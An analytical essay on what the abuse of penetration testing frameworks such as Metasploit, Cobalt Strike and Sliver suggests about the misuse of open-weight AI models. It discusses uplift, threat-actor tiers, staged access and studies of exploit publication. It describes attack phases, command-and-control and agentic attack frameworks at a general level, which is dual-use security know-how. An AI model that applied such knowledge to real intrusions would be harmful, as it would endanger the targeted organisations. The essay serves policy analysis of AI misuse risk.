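# What the abuse of penetration testing frameworks predicts about the misuse of open-weight AI models

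## What are penetration testing frameworks, and why compare them with open-weight models?

A penetration testing framework is software that bundles the steps of a network attack so that authorised testers can rehearse one. Companies and governments run these rehearsals to learn how an intruder would get into their systems before one does. The software works equally well for real intruders, and criminals and state hackers have used it for years.

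The history of penetration testing frameworks can help people decide how to release AI models. Some models can plan and carry out long stretches of a network attack on their own, and anyone can download a few of these for free. Nobody has much direct experience of the consequences. But we have more than twenty years of experience with penetration testing frameworks, which some makers gave away and others sold only to customers they had checked.

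### One authorised test

The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines penetration testing as security testing in which "assessors mimic real-world attacks" to find ways around a system's defences. A vulnerability scan only lists possible flaws, whereas a penetration tester tries to exploit them to find out whether they are real and what an intruder could reach through them. The British government's guidance page *Vulnerability and penetration testing* requires both for government digital services.

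When a hospital hires a testing firm, the two sides first agree in writing which machines the testers may test and what they may do to them, and the hospital's management signs the agreement. NIST counts this planning as the first of four phases, and no testing happens during it. In the discovery phase, the testers learn what they can from outside, including which machines respond, what software those machines run, and which known flaws that software has.

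The testers then attack by running an exploit, a program that takes advantage of one particular flaw. If it works, they gain access to one machine, often with few permissions and nothing of value nearby. They look around again from there, find something they could not see from outside, and use it to get further in. NIST draws this as a loop between attack and discovery, because most tests rely on a combination of flaws rather than a single one. If the testers reach the patient records, they stop short of doing damage and write a report that describes each flaw, rates its severity and explains how to fix it.

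Penetration testers use real exploits on live systems, and NIST warns that even experienced testers cannot rule out breaking something. The work also takes so much skilled labour that NIST says one test a year may be enough.

A framework removes much of that labour. Without one, a tester has to find or write an exploit for each flaw, a payload (the program that runs once the exploit has worked), and a way to control the machine afterwards. A framework supplies these parts ready-made for the tester to combine. Many frameworks include a command-and-control server, the computer through which an operator directs the programs planted on compromised machines. Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* (2022) describes the usual arrangement, in which the planted programs connect back to the server and the operators send commands through a separate application.

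Penetration testing frameworks are a type of offensive security tool. The term covers any published program, library or exploit that was made for testing but could also be used in a real attack.

### Free, licensed, and free again

HD Moore released Metasploit in 2003 as free, open-source software, so anyone could read, change and share its code. In *How zero-day exploits can improve security*, he told the trade publication Route Fifty that it "started out as more of a political thing". He said that only malicious hackers had good attack tools at the time, and he wanted defenders to have equally good ones. By version 4.0, the framework had about 900 exploit modules. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and built paid editions on top of it, but kept the core free.

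Raphael Mudge created Cobalt Strike in 2012 as a commercial product for what its website calls "threat-representative security tests", in which a "red team" of testers imitates a determined attacker over a longer campaign. He had taught a course on such attacks the year before, and he designed the product to automate what his students had needed to do by hand. According to Recorded Future's *Identifying Cobalt Strike Servers*, his company, Strategic Cyber, recognized that its software could do harm, vetted its users and charged significant fees. Mudge sold his interest in 2020 to Fortra, a larger security company that now owns the product, according to *Raphael Mudge*, a biographical page on Cobalt Strike's website.

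Sliver, public since 2019, is free, open-source command-and-control software from the security consultancy Bishop Fox. Bishop Fox's *Sliver* presents it as an alternative to Cobalt Strike that organisations of all sizes can use for testing. So for the last seven years a security team, or anyone else, has been able to get much the same kind of tool either by passing a seller's checks or by downloading it. Checks on the buyers of one product don't stop people from downloading a free equivalent, which makes it harder to say how much harm a given tool causes.

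### Uplift

The right measure of that harm is uplift, the extra harm an actor can do with a tool compared with the best alternative already available to that actor. Counting how often a tool turns up in attacks doesn't measure uplift, because it leaves out what the attackers could have done without the tool.

Suppose a gang breaks into ten companies a month with a popular free framework. Without it, the gang would switch to the next best framework and break into nine. The framework appears in all ten investigations, but its uplift is only one break-in a month. Suppose also that a beginner who could not have broken into any company with another tool breaks into one with this framework. The uplift is again one break-in, though the framework appears in only one investigation. If every gang preferred the same framework because it was slightly more convenient than its rivals, investigators would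 find it everywhere, but its uplift could still be small.

Moore defended Metasploit with an argument of this kind. He told Route Fifty that almost all its exploits had already appeared in real attacks, so the tool gave attackers no big advantage. That may well be true of attackers who already had those exploits, but the argument does not cover those who could not get them until Metasploit included them in a free download.

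Writers on AI took up the same idea under the name "marginal risk". Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* how much downloadable models add to the risk of misuse beyond closed models or older technology. For automated discovery of software flaws, they listed Metasploit among the tools attackers already had and judged the added risk to be low. Models have improved so much since then that this finding can't be relied on today, but the comparison they proposed is still the right one.

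Developers now include this comparison with existing tools in their safety policies. Amazon's threshold for dangerous cyber capability is "material uplift (beyond other publicly available research or tools)", which it proposes to measure with controlled trials comparing people who have the model with people who do not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rightly criticizes the policy for never defining "material". The trials also need to give the group without the model the best existing tools, because almost any model will appear to provide a large uplift if that group has only a web browser.

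Some researchers prefer a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the probability that an attack succeeds with AI, divided by the probability that it succeeds without:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{P(\text{success with AI})}{P(\text{success at baseline})}$$

The ratio is useful for comparing models, but it can mislead about harm. An attacker whose success rate rises from 1% to 3% has tripled it, but gains only two more successes per hundred attempts. A rise from 60% to 80% is an increase of only a third, but it adds twenty successes per hundred attempts.

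Whichever form one uses, the baseline moves. Each new free tool looks nearly harmless compared with the one released just before it, but the small increases can add up over many releases. The uplift from one framework can therefore be low even if the uplift from the practice of publishing frameworks is high. The same will be true of AI models.

### Novices, criminal groups and states

Uplift depends on what an actor could do anyway, so an estimate of it only makes sense for a specified type of actor. RAND, an American policy research institute, sorts attackers into five tiers, summarised in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). From least to most capable, these are amateurs, lone professionals, crime syndicates, routine operations by the most capable institutions, and those institutions' top-priority operations. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic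 Insights* also uses five levels. Three are enough for a history of tools.

A **novice** has some technical background but little or no security experience, works alone or almost alone, and depends on other people's tools. This definition matches RAND's "amateur" and is close to the "technical non-expert" in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which gives a data analyst as an example.

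An **organised criminal group** attacks for money and divides the work among its members, some of whom have years of practice. The group can buy or rent what it cannot build. It corresponds to RAND's third tier.

A **state group** works for a government or on its behalf. It can write its own tools and spend months on one target. This category covers RAND's top two tiers.

RAND's second tier falls between the novices and the criminals. It describes one person who is proficient in security, like the criminals, but whose resources are closer to the novices', with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

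AI developers use these words loosely. Zhang reviewed twelve developers' safety policies and found that five did not describe a cyber attacker at all. Microsoft's policy mentions a "low-skilled actor" without further detail. The start-up Magic was more specific, imagining a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. When two developers report on whether their models help unskilled attackers, they may have quite different people in mind.

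### Open weights, closed models and staged access

An AI model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and modify it. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out that most releases leave out the training data and the training process, even though people often call these models "open source". They also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

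A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls or rents, and customers use it through a service. The developer can watch for misuse, ban users, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with copies that people run themselves.

One position in between is staged access, which means giving a capability first, or only, to vetted users and widening access later. In April 2026, Anthropic limited public access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. As *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) observes, an AI system that can run penetration tests helps defenders and attackers find the same weaknesses. Staged access is meant to give defenders a head start, but it may be a short one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models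 on Cyber?*, from July 2026, put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed ones.

Developers have also begun to combine models with frameworks. An agentic attack framework is software that lets an AI model plan an attack and run penetration testing tools with little human direction. The model makes decisions that used to need a trained tester, while the older tools often still carry out the actions on the network.

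### What the two have in common

Penetration testing frameworks and cyber-capable models are both dual-use, meaning that the same function serves protection and attack, and both are easy to copy once somebody has the files. Defenders would also lose useful tools without them. Tse and colleagues note that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own machines to look for flaws and respond to incidents. Z.AI, which develops open models, co-authored that work and could be expected to stress the benefits, but security teams have long valued Metasploit for similar reasons. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) had already compared the code-sharing site GitHub, which hosts Metasploit, with the sites that host AI models, and discussed who should host models with offensive capabilities and on what conditions.

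In this comparison, Metasploit and Sliver correspond to open-weight models, and Cobalt Strike's customer checks correspond to staged access. The second match is less exact, because Cobalt Strike customers received a copy of the program, while users of a closed model never receive a copy of the model. Penetration testing frameworks and AI agents also differ in reach. Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) argue in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* that Metasploit opened exploits to many more people but still offered a curated set of modules and left the targeting to a human operator, and that AI agents loosen both limits.

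Whether the comparison is any use depends on what the older record can answer:

- Did publishing attack tools lead to more attacks, or mostly change which tools attackers used?
- Did novices gain the most, or groups that were already skilled?
- How did criminals come by cracked copies of Cobalt Strike, that is, copies that somebody had altered to run without a valid licence?
- Microsoft and Fortra went to court to take down the servers behind those copies, as The Record's *Microsoft, Fortra get legal permission to counter Cobalt Strike abuse* reported. Did such takedowns reduce abuse, or only cause displacement, attackers' move to another tool when one becomes harder to use?
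- What did defenders get from licence watermarks, the identifiers tied to a customer's licence that a tool embeds in what it produces, and from rules for detecting the tools?

The remaining questions concern AI directly. Who is using AI in attacks now, and do they need open weights to do so? Which of the old controls still work once a model's weights are public, and how much time does staged access gain? How confidently can anyone make forecasts about models from the history of a few programs?

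## Did publishing attack tools lead to more attacks?

Attackers adopt published tools quickly, and publication probably makes some attacks happen sooner. The evidence that it increases the total number of attacks is much weaker. The two most striking figures, attacks 98 days earlier and fifteen times as much attack activity, come from a single study, and the security flaws it compared may already have differed a good deal in other ways.

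Most of the research concerns single exploits rather than whole frameworks. Publishing an exploit means making working code available to anyone, such as in a new Metasploit module, in the public database Exploit-DB or on GitHub. Security researchers often call this code a proof of concept. Disclosing a flaw tells people that it exists but doesn't necessarily show them how to exploit it. The software's maker may release a patch before or after either event. Disclosure, exploit publication and patching often happen within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

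### A burst of attacks after each Metasploit release

Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, wanted to know how much attack traffic came from "script kiddies", people who run attack tools they don't understand well. They assumed Metasploit was the tool such people were most likely to use. Their data was almost four years of traffic recorded by about 50 sets of decoy machines in 30 countries. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact a decoy, so nearly all the traffic it receives is suspect.

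The researchers began by attacking one of their own decoys in a laboratory with the exploits in Metasploit 2.7 and recording the traffic. Then they searched the project's database for traffic that looked the same. The database grouped attacking machines into about 150,000 clusters by behavior, and about 19,000 of these matched. Many matched only because they had contacted the same kind of service in a similar way, so the researchers kept only the clusters whose busiest day fell within five days of the exploit's release, which left about 700.

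Ramirez-Silva and Dacier found that attacks jumped around a new exploit's release date and stopped after a day or two. Some came shortly before the official release. The researchers had expected attacks to build gradually as word spread, peak, and then tail off over days or weeks. The pattern didn't fit the assumption that only script kiddies used Metasploit, and they suspected organised attackers who tried each new exploit across the internet at once.

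The method produced part of this result. The study excluded every cluster that peaked at another time, so it was bound to find a peak near the release. Its filter also looked for days far above a cluster's average, which favours short bursts over slow build-ups. A looser rule added 80 more clusters that first appeared within two days of a release, regardless of when they peaked. Those also showed a burst, which is somewhat reassuring.

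The numbers were also small, with a few hundred attacking machines on the busiest day. Two of the highest peaks each came from a single exploit. The decoys mostly caught wide scans of the internet, so they would have missed a novice who attacked one chosen company.

The study is decent evidence that somebody was watching Metasploit's releases and acting on them within hours. It can't measure uplift because it has no comparison group for estimating how many attacks would have happened anyway.

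### Sooner, but not more

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared attacks on two groups of software flaws. The first were flaws that their finders announced to everyone immediately (full disclosure), and the second were flaws that finders first reported privately to the software's maker or security companies (limited disclosure).

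They wrote in *LSE Business Review* that they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's course summary of the paper. They matched the alerts to the US government's database of known flaws to get each flaw's characteristics. They then fitted a non-linear regression, along with a Cox model, which estimates how the risk of a first attack changes from day to day, and a Poisson model, which suits counts.

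After full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more firms, and firms not yet attacked faced a higher daily risk of a first attack. But the total number of attacks was about the same, and attacks started and ended sooner. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis of alerts from 960 firms, found a slight fall in the total. The 2015 paper also found that full disclosure had a larger effect in periods when many flaws were disclosed at once, perhaps because attackers prefer to strike when defenders are busy.

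The same number of attempts can do more harm if they happen earlier, because more of them hit machines that haven't been patched yet. The study is based on alerts, which record attempts, so it can't show how many succeeded.

The flaws were not assigned to the two groups at random. Someone might publicize a flaw because the software's maker had ignored private warnings, or because attackers were already using it. The study also concerns information about flaws, which may or may not include working code. It is still the best evidence that publicity changes when attacks happen, but it does not support the idea that publicity multiplies them.

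### Ninety-eight days and fifteen times

The multiplication claim comes from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7* (2021). Kenna sold software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, and it commissioned the Cyentia Institute, a research firm, to analyse the data. The data covered nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets, and almost 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. The security company Fortinet supplied records of attacks its devices detected.

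Cyentia compared exploited flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with those whose code came out after it. It plotted how exploitation built up over time in each group, and the curve for the first group ran an average of 98 days ahead of the second.

The Cyentia Institute's summary of *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* describes this number as exploitation starting 98 days earlier, while Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* says attackers outpace defenders for more than three months. Cyentia measured the average gap between two curves, and the gap widens the longer one follows them. The previous volume put it at 47 days, and Cyentia advises readers not to get too caught up in the exact figure.

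A more serious problem is that Cyentia counted time from the release of the patch. Suppose attackers always begin 60 days after a flaw becomes known. If the patch comes out on the first day, attacks begin 60 days after the patch. If the software's maker takes 40 days to produce the patch, attacks begin only 20 days after it. The chart would then show attacks starting 40 days earlier, although the attackers had not sped up. Exploit code is more likely to come out before the patch when the patch is late, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this, so late patches may account for some of the 98 days.

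Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity on average as those without, and that activity reached six times as many organisations.

Attackers were also much more likely to exploit flaws that had public code. Such code existed for 6.5% of all the flaws, attackers exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited a fifth of the flaws with public code and about 2.6% of the rest. Still, most flaws with public code had no recorded exploitation, and about two-thirds of the exploited flaws had no known public code.

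### How selection could produce the fifteenfold ratio

People choose to write exploits for important flaws in widely used software, and attackers want the same flaws for the same reasons. A large ratio can therefore arise even if publication has no effect on attacks.

In an invented example, attackers exploit 1,000 flaws. Of these, 100 are serious flaws in popular software that draw 1,000 attacks each, and 900 are minor flaws that draw 10 attacks each. Publishing exploit code does not change either number. Researchers publish code for 80 of the serious flaws and 80 of the minor ones.

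| Flaws | Number | Attacks on each | Total attacks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious, with public code | 80 | 1,000 | 80,000 |
| Minor, with public code | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Serious, without public code | 20 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Minor, without public code | 820 | 10 | 8,200 |

The 160 flaws with public code average 505 attacks each:

$$\frac{80{,}000 + 800}{160} = 505$$

The 840 flaws without it average about 34:

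$$\frac{20{,}000 + 8{,}200}{840} \approx 34$$

The ratio is 15 even though the example assumes that the code caused no attacks. Comparing only flaws of the same severity would give a ratio of exactly 1. If publication doubled the attacks on every flaw that had public code, the overall ratio would be 30, and selection would still account for most of it.

*Real-World Usability of Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts* (2025) provides direct evidence that code writers select in this way. It reports that public exploit code is most common for types of flaw that are easy to exploit, have a high impact and are already well researched. Those features would attract criminals too.

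People may also publish an exploit because attackers are already using the flaw. Poor records make it harder to tell which came first. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) checked an open collection of 5,620 dated exploitation records and found that 2,225 of them, or 40%, were Exploit-DB entries, where software had recorded the publication of an exploit as an attack. After the records were corrected, the number of flaws that appeared to have been exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86. Kenna's attack data came from different sources, including Fortinet's sensors, and may not share this fault. But anyone who used the uncorrected collection to test whether publication leads to exploitation would have found a strong but misleading correlation, because it counted publications as attacks.

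### What the studies ruled out

Kenna and Cyentia wrote that they had ruled out every other hypothesis that might explain the 98-day shift, but they tested only two. One was that early code helps defenders by leading organisations to patch sooner. Faster patching wouldn't explain why attacks come earlier, so rejecting this hypothesis provides little evidence about what caused the shift.

The other is a competing explanation. Attacks may not start earlier, and defenders may only notice them earlier because public code helps security companies write detection signatures. If so, detections should surge when a signature comes out, and signatures should come out earlier when code does. But less than 0.2% of all recorded exploitation fell on the first day of a signature's use, and signatures tended to arrive later when code preceded the patch. This is reasonable evidence against the competing explanation.

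The list did not include selection. Kenna Security's closest check for it looked only at flaws that let an attacker run code remotely, and the ratio rose to nearly 30. The check was meant to leave out flaws that attackers can exploit without any code, but it also makes the two groups more alike, so the higher ratio is some evidence against the simplest form of selection. That evidence is far from decisive, because a remote flaw in Windows and a remote flaw in an obscure website plugin are still very different targets. A better test would match flaws on their severity, the popularity of the software and the attacks already under way before publication.

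If public exploit code predicts attacks, Kenna's customers should first fix the flaws that have such code, whether the code caused the attacks or was just written for flaws that attackers already wanted to exploit. But someone deciding whether to publish exploit code needs to know whether publishing it causes attacks.

### Why attackers leave most exploits unused

Many attackers don't use every exploit they can get, so publishing a new one doesn't necessarily lead to more attacks. *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) explains why. The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of low-value machines, but not groups that pursue one valuable target.

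For a mass attacker, a new exploit has a high fixed cost, since somebody has to build it and make it reliable. Keeping an old one running costs very little. Owners patch slowly, so the old exploit goes on finding victims for months or years, and the sensible course is to keep using it until the returns have fallen far enough to justify paying for a new one. The authors derive the best time to switch:

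$$T^* = \frac{1}{\delta}\log\left(\frac{C}{r} - \frac{\delta}{\lambda+\delta}\,\Delta\theta\,N\right)$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the new exploit, $r$ is the revenue from each compromised machine, and $N$ is the number of target machines. $\Delta\theta$ is the extra share of those machines that the new exploit can compromise, $\lambda$ is the rate at which owners patch, and $\delta$ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The attacker waits longer when the new exploit is more expensive and less time when it reaches many new machines. When the cost falls to zero, the model allows for the attacker whom security planners usually assume, one who can use any flaw at any time.

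Three predictions follow: mass attackers will use only one exploit for each version of a program, because a second would reach the same machines; they will prefer flaws that are simple to exploit; and they will be slow to adopt new exploits, with gaps of at least 100 days or so.

The test of these predictions used data from the antivirus company Symantec, which had tracked attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years. When a computer was attacked twice in succession, the second attack was most likely to target the same flaw as the first, in every category of software. A computer became more likely to face an attack on a new flaw than on the old one only after about 800 days, and even among attacks 1,000 days apart, about a fifth still used the same exploit. The evidence for the second prediction is less direct. New exploits for simple flaws were associated with fewer attacked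 machines. The paper's interpretation is that an exploit that takes less work to develop needs fewer victims to be worthwhile.

Internet Explorer was an exception, because attackers often used two different flaws in the same version. The paper attributes this to one pair of flaws so similar that the Exploit-DB code for the second was a light rearrangement of the code for the first. The second exploit had taken almost no work to make, so attackers used both. This is only one case, and the explanation came after the authors had seen the data, but it illustrates how publication can encourage attacks. Free code removes most of the up-front work, so under the model attackers should adopt it sooner.

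Allodi and colleagues acknowledged that their regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in the number of attacked machines. They also acknowledged that the pattern might arise because very few people can write good exploits, or because attackers have trouble finding suppliers. They doubted the first explanation, since many sellers compete in underground markets, but they couldn't test either one. They also didn't compare flaws with and without published code.

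If the model is right, the uplift from a published exploit could be large for a popular program that had no working exploit before, and close to zero for a program that attackers could already break into reliably. An average over all exploits hides this difference.

A study from last month fits the model well. Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected large firms, almost all American, early access to Claude Mythos Preview. The firms found and disclosed many more flaws in their own products. Public exploit code for those products grew roughly in step, by about two-thirds relative to code for the products of 26 other large firms. Yet the number of flaws that attackers exploited within three months of disclosure stayed at about 6.5 a month. Mosk notes that one would expect this if attackers have limited capacity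 and choose the most profitable flaws.

More public code did not bring proportionally more exploited flaws. But exploitation is so rare that Mosk can rule out only a doubling and could easily have missed a rise of a quarter or a third. The comparison with the 26 firms ends with flaws published in May 2026, at most two months after the programme launched in early April. It also counts exploited flaws, not attacks, so a new exploit that thousands of criminals adopted would count once.

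### Does publication help defenders?

Even if publication causes some attacks, it might prevent more. Stewart and Cross (2013) summarised the two sides of a long-running dispute. Supporters of full disclosure argue that people can protect themselves only if they know exactly what the flaws are, and that publicity forces software makers to fix flaws they would rather dismiss as hypothetical. Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that attackers read the same announcements, so researchers should tell the software maker privately and wait for a patch. Those who publish working attack code add that it helps defenders detect attacks and train their staff.

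Kenna Security found that releasing exploit code before a patch did not speed up patching. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose code came out first, against 53 days for other flaws. This rules out a dramatic speed-up from early code. Kenna leans towards the view that early code slows patching, but the result doesn't show that. The count started when the flaw was published, so it included any wait for the patch to be released, which could account for the ten-day difference. The test also can't show whether early code puts pressure on software makers, because it measured how fast customers installed patches, not how fast makers wrote them.

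Mitra and Ransbotham's results are more favourable to publication. They found that attacks ended earlier after full disclosure, and took this as a sign that firms had put defences in place sooner. That is plausible, but they inferred it from when the attacks ended. Attackers who start earlier may also run out of easy victims earlier, even if nobody patches any faster.

The evidence on detection is similarly mixed. In Kenna's data, detection signatures arrived later when exploit code came out before the patch, perhaps because an early release disrupts the private coordination that normally gets signatures ready. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) examined 45 flaws, of which 37 had a published detection rule for the type of logs studied. For 33 of those, a Python exploit had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Defenders could have used the code to write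 a rule during that time, but attackers could also use it without facing a published one. The paper proposes turning public exploits into detection rules automatically, which would help defenders, though how much depends on how well the rules work.

None of these studies measured how much published exploits help train penetration testers. They surely help, since testers need working exploits and most could not write their own. But the benefit doesn't depend much on how soon an exploit is published. A tester can learn to break into a network with a three-month-old exploit, and the delay is a drawback only when a client wants to know whether this week's flaw affects its systems.

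Exploit code now comes out faster than it used to, which matters a great deal to organisations that have yet to patch. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the median delay between a flaw's disclosure and the first exploit for it on GitHub fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025. Even the quicker group in Kenna's data took an average of 53 days to apply a fix.

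In December 2025, the maintainers of a popular set of tools for building websites announced a severe flaw, known as React2Shell, and released patches the same day. Exploits began to circulate shortly afterwards. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (Singh, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) monitored blocks of otherwise unused internet addresses and found no attempts to exploit the flaw before the announcement, then a rapid escalation. This case doesn't show whether attackers needed the public exploits, because skilled people can often work out an exploit from the patch itself.

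The case against publishing exploit code early is therefore stronger than the case against publishing it at all. Early release exposes people who have had no chance to patch, and most of its supposed benefits either did not appear in Kenna's data or would remain if release were delayed. Kenna and Cyentia recommended a delay and praised Google's Project Zero team for giving users an extra 30 days to patch before it publishes full details. They also suggested, more tentatively, that releasing exploits publicly at any time helps attackers more than defenders. They based this largely on the fifteenfold ratio, which cannot support the conclusion until someone separates the effect of the code from the flaw's existing appeal to attackers.

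## Who gained more from released tools, novices or skilled groups?

Organised criminal groups probably gained the most, at least as measured by damage done. Published tools did let some novices carry out attacks that had been beyond them, but the evidence for this is mostly case reports and expert opinion. There is better evidence that skilled groups used the tools to save effort. The two effects also overlap, because the best-documented criminal gang of recent years used a penetration testing framework to put low-paid, fairly unskilled staff to work.

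### HD Moore's Law

In 2011 the security researcher Josh Corman formulated "HD Moore's Law", which is named after the creator of Metasploit and plays on Moore's Law about transistor counts. *Shattered Windows* (Rich, 2013) words it as "Casual Attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit". The idea is that a casual attacker, with little skill or patience, can do roughly what the current version of Metasploit can do. Each new module therefore makes all such attackers a little more dangerous without their having to learn anything.

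Rich explained that this was plausible because Metasploit's users did not have to write attacks by hand, and its large community sometimes turned a new exploit into a module within hours.

The opposing view is that released tools mainly help people who could already attack. They no longer need to write and maintain their own software, and they are harder to identify when everyone uses the same programs. Metasploit's origins lend this view some support, because it was built to solve a problem shared by skilled people, including professional criminals. According to TechTarget's *Metasploit Review*, the main goal was to replace an in-house collection of exploits, which were buggy and hard to maintain, with a single consistent tool.

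Both views can be true. Corman's law describes what one casual attacker can do, not how many such attackers there are or how much damage they cause. It was a slogan with no data behind it. Rich pointed out that criminals had their own toolsets and markets, some with better customer support than most legitimate security products. Metasploit's uplift was therefore small for criminals with money and contacts, and larger for novices who lacked them.

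A released tool can help an attacker in four ways:

- Entry: someone can carry out an attack that was previously beyond them.
- Lower cost: an attacker can do what they already did with less work or money.
- Scale: an attacker can hit more targets.
- Concealment: investigators find it harder to notice the attack or to work out who is behind it.

HD Moore's Law is about tools making it easier for novices to start attacking, while its critics stress that tools lower attackers' costs and help them hide. Either easier entry or lower costs can increase the scale of attacks. A group may hire people who could not have done the job without the tool, or it may spend the hours it saves on more attacks.

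### Litvak's map of open-source tools

For years people argued about this mostly from personal experience. Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, wrote in *VB2020* (2020) that very little evidence existed for either side. He tried to supply some by recording which attackers used which published tools. He covered 129 open-source tools, according to ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020), but the breakdown in The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) adds up to only 109.

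Most of the work was tracing reused code. Someone who builds a published library into malware can easily delete the messages its author wrote into the code, but disguising the machine code is much harder. The same source code produces different machine code under different settings, so Litvak explains in *The OST map* that he compiled each project in many configurations to generate all the patterns it might leave. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples. If security companies had already linked a matching sample to a group, the match connected that group to the tool. For 29 tools written as scripts, he relied on the companies' existing reports.

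Attackers of every kind used the tools, from the state espionage group DarkHotel to the criminals behind the TrickBot malware. They most often adopted memory-injection libraries, which load a program directly into a computer's memory, and remote access tools, which let an attacker control a machine from elsewhere. ReflectiveDllInjection was the most popular memory-injection library, and Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar were the most popular remote access tools. Mimikatz was by far the most used tool for moving from one machine to the next.

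Attackers mostly ignored the free tools for stealing passwords and other credentials. Litvak thought this was because underground forums offered better tools. If he was right, even capable free tools gave attackers little uplift.

Litvak sorted the adopters into three levels:

1. The least skilled copied and pasted code they barely understood, and often forgot to remove text that gave them away.
2. The middle level, mostly criminals, understood the tools well enough to customise them and fit them into their own software.
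3. The most skilled made subtle use of frameworks or built published tools into their own toolsets. Litvak associated this level mainly with state groups, though not only with them.

In *How I learned to stop worrying and love 'grey hat' tools*, Tad Heppner of the security company Sophos similarly wrote that a lot of mediocre malware contained such tools unmodified, while more creative authors changed them to add features or avoid detection.

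The popularity of memory-injection libraries supports the view that tools save skilled people work. Such a library can't attack anything until someone writes a larger program around it, so the typical user is a programmer who would rather not write the injection code. Remote access tools and command-and-control frameworks fit HD Moore's Law better, because they come ready to use. Litvak told The Daily Swig that these "pack all the features you need for your next intrusion", and questioned how beneficial it was to publish them.

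ZDNet also reported that attackers rarely used tools whose complex features required deeper understanding, even when the tools were obviously powerful. Litvak concluded that researchers who publish offensive security tools should deliberately make them complicated. ZDNet's account gives no figures, and the observation fits both positions. Novices may avoid a difficult tool because they can't work it, and skilled groups may do so because learning it would take up the time that a ready-made tool was supposed to save. Litvak's advice might deter both, but it would do little against a state group with months to spend on one target, and it would make the tool worse for honest testers.

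The map records whether a group used a tool, but not how often or with what result. It also covers mainly identified attackers, which leaves out most novices.

### Cobalt Strike's changing users

The email security company Proofpoint had seen attackers using Cobalt Strike by 2016, four years after its release. At first these were mostly capable groups. Proofpoint's *Cobalt Strike* (2021) attributed two-thirds of the campaigns it identified from 2016 to 2018 to well-resourced criminal organisations, such as FIN7, or espionage groups, such as Leviathan. Ransomware crews had joined them by 2019, when Sophos found Cobalt Strike components in attacks with the MegaCortex and Snatch ransomware. In March 2020 someone released a cracked copy of version 4.0. Proofpoint counted 161% more use by attackers in 2020 than in 2019, and criminals ran most of the 2020 campaigns that it could attribute.

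From 2019 to mid-2021, Proofpoint could attribute only 15% of Cobalt Strike campaigns to known attackers. Journalists drew large conclusions from this figure. TechRepublic's *How legitimate security tool Cobalt Strike is being used in cyberattacks* took it as a sign that "more commonplace attackers" had started using the tool, and Cybersecurity Dive wrote that its use by known attackers had fallen sharply.

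The second reading is a mistake, because what fell was their share of the campaigns. If the total number of campaigns grew more than about 4.4 times between the two periods, known groups ran more of them than before:

$$\frac{0.667}{0.15} \approx 4.4$$

TechRepublic's interpretation is more reasonable, but the 15% figure does not establish it, because the other 85% were campaigns that Proofpoint could not attribute to anyone. Less skilled criminals surely ran some of these, but others may have come from capable groups that were new or had hidden their involvement. Proofpoint noted that attribution gets harder when everyone uses the same tool.

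Part of the growth may also reflect a change in how existing users worked. Proofpoint mostly sees the start of an attack, when a malicious email arrives. Attackers had often installed Cobalt Strike later, after other malware had let them in, but they increasingly delivered it at the start. The criminal group that Proofpoint calls TA800 made this switch in February 2021. A group that switched would appear more often in Proofpoint's data even if it attacked no more often.

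Still, large numbers of criminals adopted a tool that mostly well-funded groups had used before. Sherrod DeGrippo, who directed threat research at Proofpoint, said the tool had "gone fully mainstream in the crimeware world".

State groups kept using Cobalt Strike. In December 2020, investigators revealed that attackers had planted a backdoor in a popular network-monitoring program made by SolarWinds. They traced the operation to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service and found that the attackers had used Beacon, the program Cobalt Strike plants on compromised machines. The group had been using Cobalt Strike since at least 2018 and had adapted it to its own needs. Attackers who could secretly tamper with a major company's software could also have written their own remote-control program, but Cobalt Strike saved them work and made them look like many other attackers.

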